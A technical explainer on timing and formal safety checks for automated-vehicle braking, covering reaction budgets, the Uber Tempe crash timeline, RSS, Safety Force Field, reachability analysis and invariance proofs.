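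A chain of programs can be late even when each program is on time, so bounding each one separately is also not enough. In Autoware, an open-source driving system that Yano and Azumi use as their example, a 100-millisecond timer triggers object tracking and a 30-millisecond timer triggers the control program. A result that just misses both timers waits a total of 130 milliseconds. Engineers therefore calculate the maximum reaction time, the longest time from an event to the first output that takes it into account, over every possible alignment of the timers. The two waits in the example budget come from the same kind of calculation. Starting the check whenever a new perception result arrives would remove the second of those waits, provided the check always finished before the next result came.

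Yano and Azumi accept that rare deadline misses will still happen, and describe methods that detect them early by comparing the computer's progress with intermediate thresholds. If perception should have completed half its work after 0.05 seconds and has not, the car can start its emergency stop before the deadline passes. The program that performs the stop needs the highest priority, so that the overload that delayed perception cannot delay the stop too.

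If the check misses its deadline, the budget depends on what the hardware does in the meantime. Xu and colleagues describe two common rules: repeat the last command, or send zero. The example car could keep accelerating under the first rule and coast under the second. Neither rule brakes the car, so each missed check adds one 0.10-second period to the budget. If the designer can show that the check never misses more than three times in a row, the budget is 0.90 seconds, which is still within the time-to-harm of 0.95 seconds. A fourth miss would raise it to 1.00 second, which is too long. Hardware that brakes whenever permission does not arrive avoids this added time, so choosing the rule is part of designing the switch to braking.

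### The same comparison in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 already requires a similar comparison. Its fault tolerant time interval runs from a fault to a possible hazardous event, assuming no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism's fault handling time interval is the time from the fault to its detection plus the time from detection until the car reaches a safe state or an emergency mode of operation. The fault handling time interval must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval. Detection time includes the wait for the next diagnostic test, just as the reaction budget includes a full checking period.

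Suppose a fault makes the driving controller command 2 m/s² of acceleration towards the crate. Detection, including the check and its message, takes up to 0.35 seconds and the brakes take 0.25, so handling the fault takes up to 0.60 seconds. The tolerant interval is 0.95 seconds if it ends at the point of no return, and a misleading 2.65 seconds if it ends at contact. Engineers set this interval during design for the driving situations they consider, whereas a permission check recalculates time-to-harm for the car's current situation.

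### Where the clock starts

The point at which a brake test starts measuring affects which delays belong in the budget. The US brake standard for cars and light trucks, FMVSS No. 135, measures stopping distance from the moment someone applies force to the pedal. In June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed adding a starting point for automated cars with no pedal. The measurement would start when the driving system transmits the electronic brake command, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026; republished by Mondaq, 2026).

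NHTSA's *FMVSS Updates Brake Pedal Requirements* confirms that the limits on stopping distance would stay the same. The comment period was to close on July 27, but NHTSA (2026) extended it by 30 days.

A stopping distance measured from the command includes the transmission time and the brake build-up. It leaves out the delays from the sensor, perception, waiting for the check and running the check, so of the first 0.35 seconds of the example budget, the test covers only the short transmission time.

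The usual error is to count the brake build-up twice or not at all. In the example, full braking from 20 m/s takes 33.3 m, and the car covers up to 5 m more while the force builds up, so a test measured from the brake command would give 38.3 m. A designer who uses 38.3 m as the stopping distance and also puts 0.25 seconds in the reaction-time budget counts those 5 m twice, and the check will interrupt the car too early. If the designer instead uses 33.3 m and leaves out the 0.25 seconds, the car starts braking 5 m too late and hits the crate at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h).

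Folding the build-up delay into the braking rate b causes a subtler error, because the formula v²/(2b) then underestimates stopping distances at lower speeds. A car that stops from 20 m/s in 38.3 m brakes at an average of 5.2 m/s². Using that average for b gives a stopping distance of 9.6 m from 10 m/s, but the car needs 10.8 m, because the delay takes up a larger share of a short stop. Keeping the delay separate from the braking rate avoids this.

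### The second that Uber's car waited

One night in March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, includes a timeline from the car's own data. The car travelled at 20 m/s, the same speed as the example car, for most of the approach.

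| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 20 m/s | The classification switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle, and the predicted path never crosses the car's |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | The software places an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it |
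| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | It places a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The second ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | 16.5 m/s | The operator brakes |

Uber called the 1-second wait "action suppression" and added it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

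NTSB notes that when the wait began, avoiding the woman already required harder braking than the system permitted, so the wait alone did not make the crash unavoidable. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. Under the jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained.

Under the same limits, a car at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, and the Volvo was 42 m from the point of impact about 2.3 seconds before the collision. With a 1-second wait added, the software had to recognise the emergency more than 3 seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking the woman for over 2 seconds, but it discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her classification, so it kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. A reaction-time budget that counts only computing time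 would leave out this kind of delay.

The wait used up the time in which braking could have reduced the impact speed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when it recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², without the jerk limit, would have reduced the impact speed from 17 m/s to about 8 m/s. The system was designed not to brake hard after the wait if braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber later changed this rule.

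Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and would have hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably optimistic. Its system would have reacted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but it would have braked at once.

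### Why a human rarely fits the budget

Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. She looked down at the centre console about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive operator, watching the road throughout, would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact. Earlier in the trip, Uber's operator had taken 3 seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging.

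*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from automation. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

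Even the shortest of these averages exceeds the entire 0.60-second budget. The car must also detect the problem and issue the request, which takes up to 0.35 seconds, and the brakes need 0.25 seconds after the driver presses the pedal. With a takeover of 2.72 seconds, the total comes to 3.32 seconds. A car that holds 20 m/s covers 66 m in that time and another 33 m while stopping, about 100 m in total, but the crate is only 60 m away.

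Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, so a sizeable share of drivers need much longer than the mean. Drivers given less time respond faster, but they take over badly and tend to overreact. If a takeover request comes much earlier, drivers may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

A handover can work for events the car foresees well in advance, such as reaching the end of its mapped area. In that case, Uber's system alerted the operator early and began to slow the car if the operator did not respond. The car needs the same fallback wherever a driver does not respond, so the permission check must leave enough time for the car to brake on its own.

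## Calculating how much time is left

The reaction budget stays the same, but time-to-harm shrinks as the car approaches the crate, so the check must recalculate it every cycle. For one car and one stationary obstacle on a straight road, this means solving a quadratic equation. Turning and crossing traffic needs more complex methods, some of which produce figures that a permission check cannot safely use.

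### The example car in full

If the car starts at speed v and accelerates at a, then after t seconds it has covered vt + at²/2 metres and is moving at v + at. It reaches the point of no return when the remaining gap equals the stopping distance from its new speed:

d − vt − at²/2 = (v + at)²/(2b)

At a steady 20 m/s, a is zero and the equation becomes 60 − 20t = 33.3, so t is 1.33 seconds. Contact would come at 3.0 seconds. If the driving controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the equation becomes

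60 − 20t − t² = (20 + 2t)²/12

which simplifies to t² + 20t − 20 = 0. The positive solution is t = −10 + √120 = 0.95 seconds.

Working in distance gives the same result. Each metre the car travels shortens the gap by a metre. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² over that metre, it also needs an extra third of a metre to stop, because braking at 6 m/s² removes speed three times as fast as the acceleration added it. Each metre therefore uses up 1.33 m of the 26.7 m to spare, so the car can travel 20 m before it must start braking. Accelerating from 20 m/s, it covers that distance in 0.95 seconds.

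Time-to-harm is defined for the worst allowed disturbance, which here is full acceleration. At every moment, full acceleration produces the smallest gap and the highest speed the car could have by then, so no other sequence of commands can take the car out of the stoppable set sooner.

To apply the reaction budget, the check doesn't even have to solve the quadratic. It can assume that the car accelerates for the whole reaction budget, written ρ, and then brakes, and compare the total distance with the gap. The smallest gap it can permit is

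vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

If the car starts braking after 0.60 seconds, it travels 12.4 m before braking and another 37.5 m while braking from 21.2 m/s, for a total of 49.8 m (adding before rounding). If it starts braking after 1.0 second, the total is 61.3 m, which is 1.3 m more than the available distance.

Suppose the budget is 0.60 seconds and the controller holds 20 m/s. The car reaches the 49.8 m limit after about half a second, and the check denies permission. The car stops just as it reaches the crate if the controller accelerates as hard as it can until the brakes act, or 4.5 m short if the controller holds its speed. To leave some distance even in the worst case, a designer has to add a margin to the formula, like the 0.2 m for the warehouse robot.

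### Two mistakes in the comparison

Comparing the reaction budget with the 2.65 seconds to contact under full acceleration is a mistake because it leaves out the braking distance. With a budget of 0.60 seconds, this check keeps giving permission until the gap is 12.4 m, and the brakes reach full force only as the car hits the crate at 21.2 m/s.

The opposite mistake is to add the whole braking time to the budget. From 21.2 m/s the car takes 3.5 seconds to stop, so the check requires 4.1 seconds to contact. At 60 m the car has 2.65 seconds, so the check denies permission even though the car could stop with 10 m to spare.

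| Rule at 20 m/s | Smallest gap the check permits | Worst case after a refusal at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contact above 0.60 s | 12.4 m | Hits the crate at 21.2 m/s |
| Time-to-harm above 0.60 s | 49.8 m | Stops at the crate |
| Time to contact above 0.60 s plus 3.5 s of braking | 99.8 m | Stops 50 m short |

The last rule assumes that the car keeps moving at full speed while braking. For the example car, the right allowance for braking is 1.64 seconds, because an accelerating car 49.8 m from the crate would reach it in 2.24 seconds, and the reaction takes 0.60 seconds of that time.

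### A moving car in front

If the obstacle is another car driving in the same direction, the gap can be smaller, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate how much smaller in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision. It cannot guarantee that the car is never hit, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it.

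Their worst case has the car in front braking as hard as the designer allows for, at b_f, from its speed v_f. The car behind accelerates for the whole reaction time and then brakes at its guaranteed rate. Each car eventually stops, and the gap has to cover the difference between the distances they travel:

smallest safe gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the formula for the stationary crate, so the crate is simply a car in front with a speed of zero.

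Comparing only the final positions works because the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or at the end. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the gap grows while the rear car is slower than the front car. Once their speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one because it brakes harder, and the gap then shrinks until both have stopped.

The argument holds only if the front car brakes harder than the rear car, and the formula can fail otherwise. Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind a lorry travelling at 15 m/s, which the designer assumes will brake at no more than 5 m/s². Ignoring the reaction time, the formula gives a required gap of 25 − 22.5 = 2.5 m. But the car stops before the lorry does, and it closes 4.2 m on the lorry before their speeds match. If it starts braking with a gap of 2.5 m, it hits the lorry while both are moving.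 A designer who assumes strong brakes on the automated car and weak ones on the vehicle in front has to check the gap throughout the manoeuvre.

For the example car, suppose the car in front also drives at 20 m/s and may brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so with a 0.60-second budget the smallest safe gap is 49.8 − 25 = 24.8 m, or 1.24 seconds of driving. The car in front can also be treated as a wall 25 m beyond its current position. A car following 35 m behind it then has a wall 60 m ahead, and its time-to-harm is again 0.95 seconds.

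When the gap becomes too small, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prescribes a "proper response". The car may still accelerate within its limit during the reaction time, but then it must brake at no less than the guaranteed rate until the gap is safe again. When two cars drive towards each other, the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. Two of the example cars, each at 20 m/s, need 99.6 m between them. The model can require harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, proves the same-direction and oncoming cases as separate theorems. It assumes that a car must stop completely before reversing.

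The model handles traffic with many vehicles one pair at a time. For each neighbouring vehicle, the check calculates the highest acceleration it may allow, then applies the lowest of these limits. This keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of vehicles, but it works only because no rule requires a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

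### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a rival model from NVIDIA, which makes computers for automated cars. It starts from a "safety procedure", which in the simplest case means braking firmly until the car has stopped. The model plots the car's future positions against time, and the region between this braking and the hardest braking physically possible is the car's "claimed set". Every road user has one, and the model requires all of them to carry out their safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap.

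Under the rule, the example car must brake 33.3 m from a stationary crate, which is its stopping distance. Behind a car that also drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², it must brake at 8.3 m, the difference between the two stopping distances. These gaps are smaller than the other model's 49.8 m and 24.8 m because Nistér and colleagues leave reaction time out of the rule. They want a standard that observers can test by watching when a car starts to brake, so a manufacturer with slow computers must send the brake command earlier. If we add a reaction time of 0.60 seconds, during which the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the two models give the same gaps in these cases.

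The models differ more when cars steer. NVIDIA characterises models like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as treating distances along and across the road separately and requiring at least one of them to be safe. Nistér and colleagues object that a car pushing slowly and diagonally into a congested lane keeps neither distance safe, so this rule forbids a manoeuvre that drivers need every day. Their model calculates the overlap of the claimed sets in both directions at once. It permits any combination of steering and braking that reduces the overlap at least as much as the safety procedure would. If a car cuts in too closely, it has to steer back but doesn't have to brake, and the car beside it may brake or steer away.

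To allow for sensor errors, the NVIDIA team uses the least favourable value in each confidence interval, so the obstacle is assumed to be as near and as fast as the data allow. Three separate perception systems each produce a set of permitted actions, and the car may take any action that at least two of them permit. The claim that no collisions occur holds only if every road user follows the rule, and neither model can prevent a collision that somebody else is determined to cause.

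### Reachable sets

Both models rely on knowing the worst thing each road user can do, such as braking as hard as possible, but this is not always known. A car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing might hit them by speeding up, or by slowing down when it would otherwise have passed first. No single disturbance is the worst in every state, so the check has to consider all possible disturbances.

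The general tool is the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given time under any allowed disturbance. For the example car, suppose the controller may command anything from braking at 6 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². After 0.60 seconds, the speed is between 16.4 and 21.2 m/s and the gap is between 47.6 and 49.1 m. The check can permit the action if all these states are in the stoppable set. The worst state, a gap of 47.6 m at 21.2 m/s, is in that set because the car needs 37.5 m to stop. After 1.0 second, the worst state is a gap of 39 m at 22 m/s, which is outside the stoppable set.

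The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a reachable set, which describes one exact moment, from a reachable tube, which covers every moment up to then. A collision check needs the tube because the set can miss an earlier collision. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path after one second and has left it by three, the set at three seconds doesn't show that the car may have hit them at two.

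The designer can also calculate backward from a collision to find all the states from which it could follow. The designer can do this once, in advance, and store the result for the car to look up. A forward calculation works out where the car could go from its present state, so the check has to repeat it each time the state changes.

### The game between vehicle and disturbance

The best-known backward method treats driving as a game between two players. One controls the vehicle and tries to keep it out of a set of failure states, while the other controls the disturbance and tries to push the vehicle into them. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that have to stay five miles apart, where the pilot of one is the first player and the other aircraft is the disturbance.

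1. Choose a function l of the state that is positive when nothing is wrong and zero or negative in a failure. For the car, the gap d will do.
2. Define the value V of a state as the smallest l that will ever occur from there on, if the vehicle plays as well as it can and the disturbance plays as badly for the vehicle as it can.
3. Cover the state space with a grid of points and start with V = l everywhere.
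4. At each point, look one short time step ahead. For each control the vehicle could choose, find the disturbance that leads to the lowest V, and then pick the control for which that lowest value is highest. The new V is this number or l, whichever is smaller.
5. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The vehicle is not guaranteed to avoid failure from states where V is zero or less. Engineers call the set of these states a backward reachable tube. The remaining states form the safe set, and the control picked in step 4 keeps the vehicle there.

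As the time step shrinks, the rule in step 4 becomes an equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, writes it in essentially this form:

min { ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ( ∇V · f(x, u, w) ), l − V } = 0

Here u is the vehicle's control, w is the disturbance, f is the model (which gives the state's rate of change) and ∇V is the slope of V in each direction of the state space. The term with the maximum and minimum is the rate at which V changes when the control and the disturbance are both chosen optimally.

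The equation can be solved by hand for the example car. If the car brakes at b, its gap is smallest when it stops, so V = d − v²/(2b). At 60 m and 20 m/s, V is 26.7 m. This solution satisfies the equation because the smaller of its two terms is zero. In the first term, V changes at the rate −v − (v/b) × (the car's acceleration), and braking at b maximizes this rate at −v + v = 0. ∂V/∂t is also zero because V no longer changes with the length of the calculation. The second term, l − V, is v²/(2b), which is never negative. V is zero where d = v²/(2b), which is the boundary of the stoppable set.

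The game favours the disturbance, which can depend at each instant on the control the vehicle has just chosen, but not on the vehicle's future choices. Bansal and colleagues explain that the guarantee has to cover whichever possible disturbance is worst for the chosen control, even though wind doesn't react to steering. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative for this reason.

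This game finds the doomed states, but it does not give time-to-harm because it assumes the vehicle responds perfectly from the first instant. Borquez adds a second calculation. It uses the doomed states as the failure set, runs for only one control period, and assumes that the vehicle's control and the disturbance both work against safety. The result contains every state from which the vehicle could become doomed before the next control update. If we replace the control period with the reaction budget, the result contains every state whose time-to-harm is no longer than the budget. For the example car at 20 m/s, the calculation moves the boundary from 33.3 m to 49.8 m.

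Borquez wanted to fix a flaw in filters that override the controller only at the edge of the doomed states. A robot that updates its commands several times a second can cross that edge between updates. Engineers commonly enlarge the doomed set by a hand-tuned margin. He tested his version in simulation on a small robot moving at 0.3 m/s among round obstacles, with control periods from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. In the runs he plots for a 0.2-second period, the robot hit an obstacle with the original boundary but not with the enlarged one. He assumed that the robot knew its own position and dynamics exactly.

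### Why the cost explodes

Borquez's robot has a state of three numbers, two for position and one for heading, and the grid of 101 by 281 by 181 has just over 5 million points. Each further number in the state adds a dimension to the grid. With 100 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points, a five-dimensional grid has 10 billion and a six-dimensional grid has a trillion. *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) reports that the calculation typically becomes intractable at six dimensions or more. Two cars on a flat road, each with a position, a heading and a speed, have eight numbers between them, or five if the second car's position and heading are described relative to the first.

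Storing the answer in advance moves the computation out of the car but does not reduce it. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, NVIDIA researchers Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) solve the game offline, then look up the result while evaluating a perception system to find which obstacles are close enough to matter if the software misjudges them. Like Borquez in his second step, they let both cars steer towards a collision. Their reason also applies to the permission check in the example. Two cars may never meet if they only brake in a straight line, but the same two cars can collide if they swerve towards each other, and a check that uses only gap and speed cannot detect that danger.

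Another remedy is to split a large problem into several small ones, which Bansal and colleagues describe for systems whose parts interact weakly enough. One can also replace the grid with a neural network. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the equation approximately, and reinforcement learning, which improves its estimates from sampled experience. Both can handle problems that are too large for a grid. But a network that only approximately satisfies the equation may classify a state as safe when harm is already unavoidable. The designer must therefore bound the network's error before the check can rely on it, which takes much of the same work as solving the problem on a grid.

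### Solving the game for one moment only

*Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Weng, Rao and colleagues, 2020) avoids the grid with a method called MPrISM, which solves the game only for the car's current state. It divides the next second into ten steps. For each other road user and each step, it calculates how close that road user and the automated car could be if the road user tries to cause a crash and the car tries to escape, with both braking, accelerating and steering within their physical limits. If the distance is 2 m or less, the method records a collision at that step. The result is the earliest collision time across all road users, and a car with no collision within the second counts as safe.

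To make the calculation fast enough, the team simplifies the motion so that each step becomes a standard optimisation problem. They also assume that at most one road user behaves aggressively while the others cooperate, so the method can check road users one at a time, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does. With five road users and eight parallel processes, the method handled more than 20 traffic situations a second.

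The team applied MPrISM to track tests of two commercially available cars, in which a car in front steered aside and revealed a stationary one. One car stopped in time, and MPrISM never found a possible collision within the next second. The other crashed, and 0.23 seconds before the impact MPrISM gave 0.2 seconds, which is accurate for a method that counts in tenths of a second.

The method suits such evaluations, but it cannot supply the time for a permission check. It measures the time to contact and assumes the car responds at once, so it treats a state as safe if the car can avoid a collision for one second. If the example car is 25 m from the crate with no room to steer and brakes at 6 m/s², it travels 17 m in the next second without hitting the crate, so MPrISM with the one-second setting would find no collision. But the car needs 33.3 m to stop. A look-ahead of 1.5 seconds would reveal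 the collision, because by then the car is within 2 m of the crate. If the gap were just under 33.3 m, the look-ahead would have to be about 2.5 seconds. The calculation is fast because it assumes that speeds change little, and that assumption gets worse as the look-ahead grows.

### Time as the barrier

The adversarial time-to-collision assumes that one agent coasts while the other chases it at full acceleration. Because the coasting agent doesn't try to escape, the calculated time stays short when danger is near. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* uses this time in a controller. The designer sets a critical time, meant to be long enough for an emergency manoeuvre. The controller chooses the command closest to the desired one, subject to a limit on how quickly the time-to-collision may fall towards the critical value. With this limit,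 the time-to-collision serves as a control barrier function in place of the usual distance.

Calculating the adversarial time exactly requires simulating the chase each time, so a small neural network estimates it from the relative position and the speeds. The network was trained on 50,000 seconds of simulated flight. For adversarial times below 10 seconds, its average error was well under one second.

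In a two-dimensional test, one agent had to cross the path of another with random noise in its motion. It avoided a collision in 91.8% of 1,000 trials, compared with a theoretical guarantee of 75%, and reached its goal in 63%. A competing method based on the direction of approach avoided collisions in 97.6% of trials but reached the goal in 6%, because it rarely crossed the other agent's path. In a second test, five pursuers chased one aircraft in three dimensions for 50,000 simulated seconds, and could fly 50% faster than it. The aircraft had 3.7 collisions per 100 seconds with the time-based controller and 16.2 with a distance-based one. The time-based controller did better because it used speed and vertical movement, which the distance-based controller largely ignored.

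These results show that time is a better basis than distance when other agents are faster, though according to the paper the comparison was not meant to prove superiority over the best existing methods. The results apply only partly to a permission check. The collision rates come from a contest the aircraft could not win, so they don't show how often a car that starts in its stoppable set would collide. An average error of several tenths of a second matters little next to the 5-second critical time in the flight test, but it could use up most of the example car's 0.95 seconds. The adversarial time also runs until contact, so the critical time must leave room for braking. With the crate as the coasting agent and the car as the pursuer, the adversarial time is 2.65 seconds. The critical time would have to be 1.5 seconds at 10 m/s, 2.24 seconds at 20 m/s and 3.0 seconds at 30 m/s.

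### Which way the estimate may be wrong

Every method here makes approximations, and whether they make the estimate too long or too short matters more than the size of the error. If a permission check underestimates time-to-harm, the car brakes unnecessarily, but if it overestimates, the car may get permission when it can no longer stop. Because the estimate must never be too long, the designer assumes a shorter gap, a higher speed and weaker brakes than are likely, and includes more disturbances than can really occur. The program should also round down. If it advances the example car in steps of 0.1 seconds and finds the car inside the stoppable set at 0.9 seconds and outside at 1.0, it should return 0.9.

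Some methods deliberately err towards overestimating the time left. In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff estimate the last moment on the current trajectory at which an evasive manoeuvre still exists, and their estimate is never earlier than the true moment. They intended it for an emergency system that brakes only once a human driver has no evasive manoeuvre left.

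The method computes reachable sets for the car itself. It picks a candidate moment on the trajectory and calculates all the positions and speeds the car could reach one step later with any steering, braking or acceleration. It removes the states that collide with something, calculates the next step from those that remain, and repeats this up to a horizon of 3 seconds. If no states remain, the car can't avoid a collision from that moment. A binary search, which halves the range of candidates each time, finds the earliest such moment.

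To keep the computation fast, the team represents the car as a point that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction, which is more than a real car can do. They also enlarge the sets slightly at each step. Both choices can add escapes that don't exist but never remove a real one. If a set is empty, the driver therefore has no escape, but if it isn't, an escape may or may not exist. Enlarging a reachable set makes the estimate of the time left too short if the set covers what the disturbances can do, and too long if it covers what the car can do to escape.

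The team also searched for actual evasive trajectories with the same simplified car, to see how close the upper bound was. For a car at 20 m/s with a stationary obstacle in its lane on a rural road, the bound was 0.79 seconds and the latest trajectory they found branched off at 0.72. The figures were 1.1 and 1.0 seconds at an urban junction, and 0.5 and 0.3 at a T-junction with three other road users. The calculation for one candidate took less than 0.1 seconds, but a search over 30 candidates may need five such calculations unless it starts from the previous cycle's answer. Predicting the movement of each road user took around 0.03 seconds more.

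A permission check on the rural road should use the lower figure of 0.72 seconds, because a calculated trajectory shows that an escape exists at that moment, at least for the simplified car. If the check had a reaction budget of 0.75 seconds and used the upper bound of 0.79, it would let the car go on, although nobody has found an escape that starts later than 0.72 seconds. Even the lower figure assumes that the car follows its planned path until then, that it can accelerate sideways or brake at 10 m/s², and that being clear of obstacles after 3 seconds is enough. A trajectory that ends with the car still moving towards a parked van would therefore count as an escape. Söntges and colleagues list end states that stay safe indefinitely as future work.

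## Proving that the vehicle can always still stop

Having enough time left at one check shows only that the car is safe for the next 0.60 seconds. To cover the whole drive, the designer proves that the stoppable set is forward invariant, meaning that a car that starts inside the set stays inside it, no matter how long it drives or what the driving controller proposes.

Control engineers often call such sets positively invariant. Blanchini (1999), in *Set invariance in control*, reviewed the literature on them and described their use in control under constraints, robustness analysis and optimisation. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, gives one reason they are so common. If a system can never reach some point, it is already in an invariant set that doesn't contain that point. So if a car will never reach an unsafe state, an invariant set exists that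 proves it, and the remaining task is to find that set.

### The condition at the edge

Gap and speed change continuously, so a car can leave the stoppable set only by crossing its edge. To prove that the car stays in the set, we only need to examine its motion at the edge. Nagumo proved this in a 1942 paper in German, which Menner and Lavretsky translated into English in 2024. *Flight Control with Operational Constraints* (2026) uses the theorem as a basis for enforcing limits on aircraft controls.

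*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the exact statement. Take a system x′ = f(x) in which every starting state has exactly one future. A closed set S is forward invariant if and only if, at every point x on its boundary, f(x) lies in the tangent cone of S at x. The tangent cone is the set of directions that lead into S or run along its edge. If S consists of the states where a smooth function h is at least zero, and h has a non-zero slope at the edge, the condition becomes

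h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

The proof requires each starting state to have only one possible future. If a car's speed obeyed v′ = 2√v, a car at rest could stay at rest for ever or move off, reaching speed t² after time t. Both motions satisfy the equation, so zero acceleration at standstill would not prove that the car stays at rest.

For the car and the crate, h is the spare distance, the gap minus the stopping distance:

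h = d − v²/(2b)

Since d′ = −v and v′ = a, its rate of change is

h′ = −v − (v/b) × a = −v(1 + a/b)

When the car brakes at exactly b, the bracket is zero and h stays constant. Harder braking makes h rise, and weaker braking makes it fall. At 20 m/s, a coasting car loses spare distance at 20 m per second, and a car braking at 3 m/s² loses it at 10 m per second. At the edge of the stoppable set, the condition therefore requires braking at b or more. Then h stays at or above zero until the car stops, when h equals the gap, so the car stops without hitting the crate.

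### The induction over checks

Nagumo's condition requires full braking at the instant the car reaches the edge of the stoppable set, but the example car's brakes can take 0.60 seconds to respond. The check must therefore refuse permission before the car gets there. It grants permission only if every state the car could be in during the 0.60 seconds after a sensor reading, under every allowed disturbance, lies in the stoppable set.

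The proof needs the braking that follows a refusal to take hold while the previous permission still covers the car. Suppose a check permits an action based on a reading taken at time t. The next reading follows by t + 0.10, perception has processed it by t + 0.20, and a check uses it by t + 0.30. If that check refuses, the brake command arrives by t + 0.35 and the brakes reach full force by t + 0.60, which is within the time the earlier permission covers.

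1. Before its first permission, the car stands still with the brakes on and some gap in front of it, so it is in the stoppable set.
2. Suppose a check permits an action on a reading taken at t. The check has tested every state the car could be in until t + 0.60, so the car is in the stoppable set for all of that time.
3. If the next check also permits, step 2 applies again from the newer reading. That reading falls inside the previous 0.60 seconds, so no moment goes uncovered.
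4. If the next check refuses, full braking acts by t + 0.60. By step 2 the car is still in the stoppable set at that moment, and from then on h cannot fall. The car stays in the set until it stops.
5. If a later check grants permission again, while the car is braking or after it has stopped, step 2 applies from the new reading.

Every moment of the drive falls under one of these steps, so the car never leaves the set. The argument does not depend on how the driving controller works.

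The state at which the check refuses need not pass the test. Suppose the car holds 20 m/s and successive readings give gaps of 52, 50 and 48 m. At that speed the check permits only gaps of at least 49.8 m, so it permits at 50 m and refuses at 48 m. Full braking takes effect no later than 0.60 seconds after the 50 m reading. Even if the controller instead accelerated as hard as it could for those 0.60 seconds, the car would then be 37.6 m from the crate at 21.2 m/s and would stop 19 cm short of it.

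A weaker rule, which permits whenever the car could stop if its brakes acted at the moment of the reading, breaks the induction at step 4. The car needs 33.3 m to stop, so the check would permit at 34 m from the crate and refuse at 32 m. If the car holds its speed until the brakes act, it is then 22 m from the crate and hits it at 11.7 m/s.

For the car and the crate, the check only has to test the state after 0.60 seconds of full acceleration, because h falls throughout that time. With crossing traffic, it has to test the whole reachable tube.

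### What the proof assumes

The conclusion holds only if all of the following do:

- The first permission comes while the car is stationary or already stoppable.
- The sensors never report a longer gap or a lower speed than the worst case the check allows for, and they miss no obstacle in the lane.
- Until the brakes act, nothing makes the car accelerate at more than 2 m/s², including a downhill slope.
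- The crate does not move towards the car, and the car drives straight at it, so the gap shrinks exactly as fast as the car moves.
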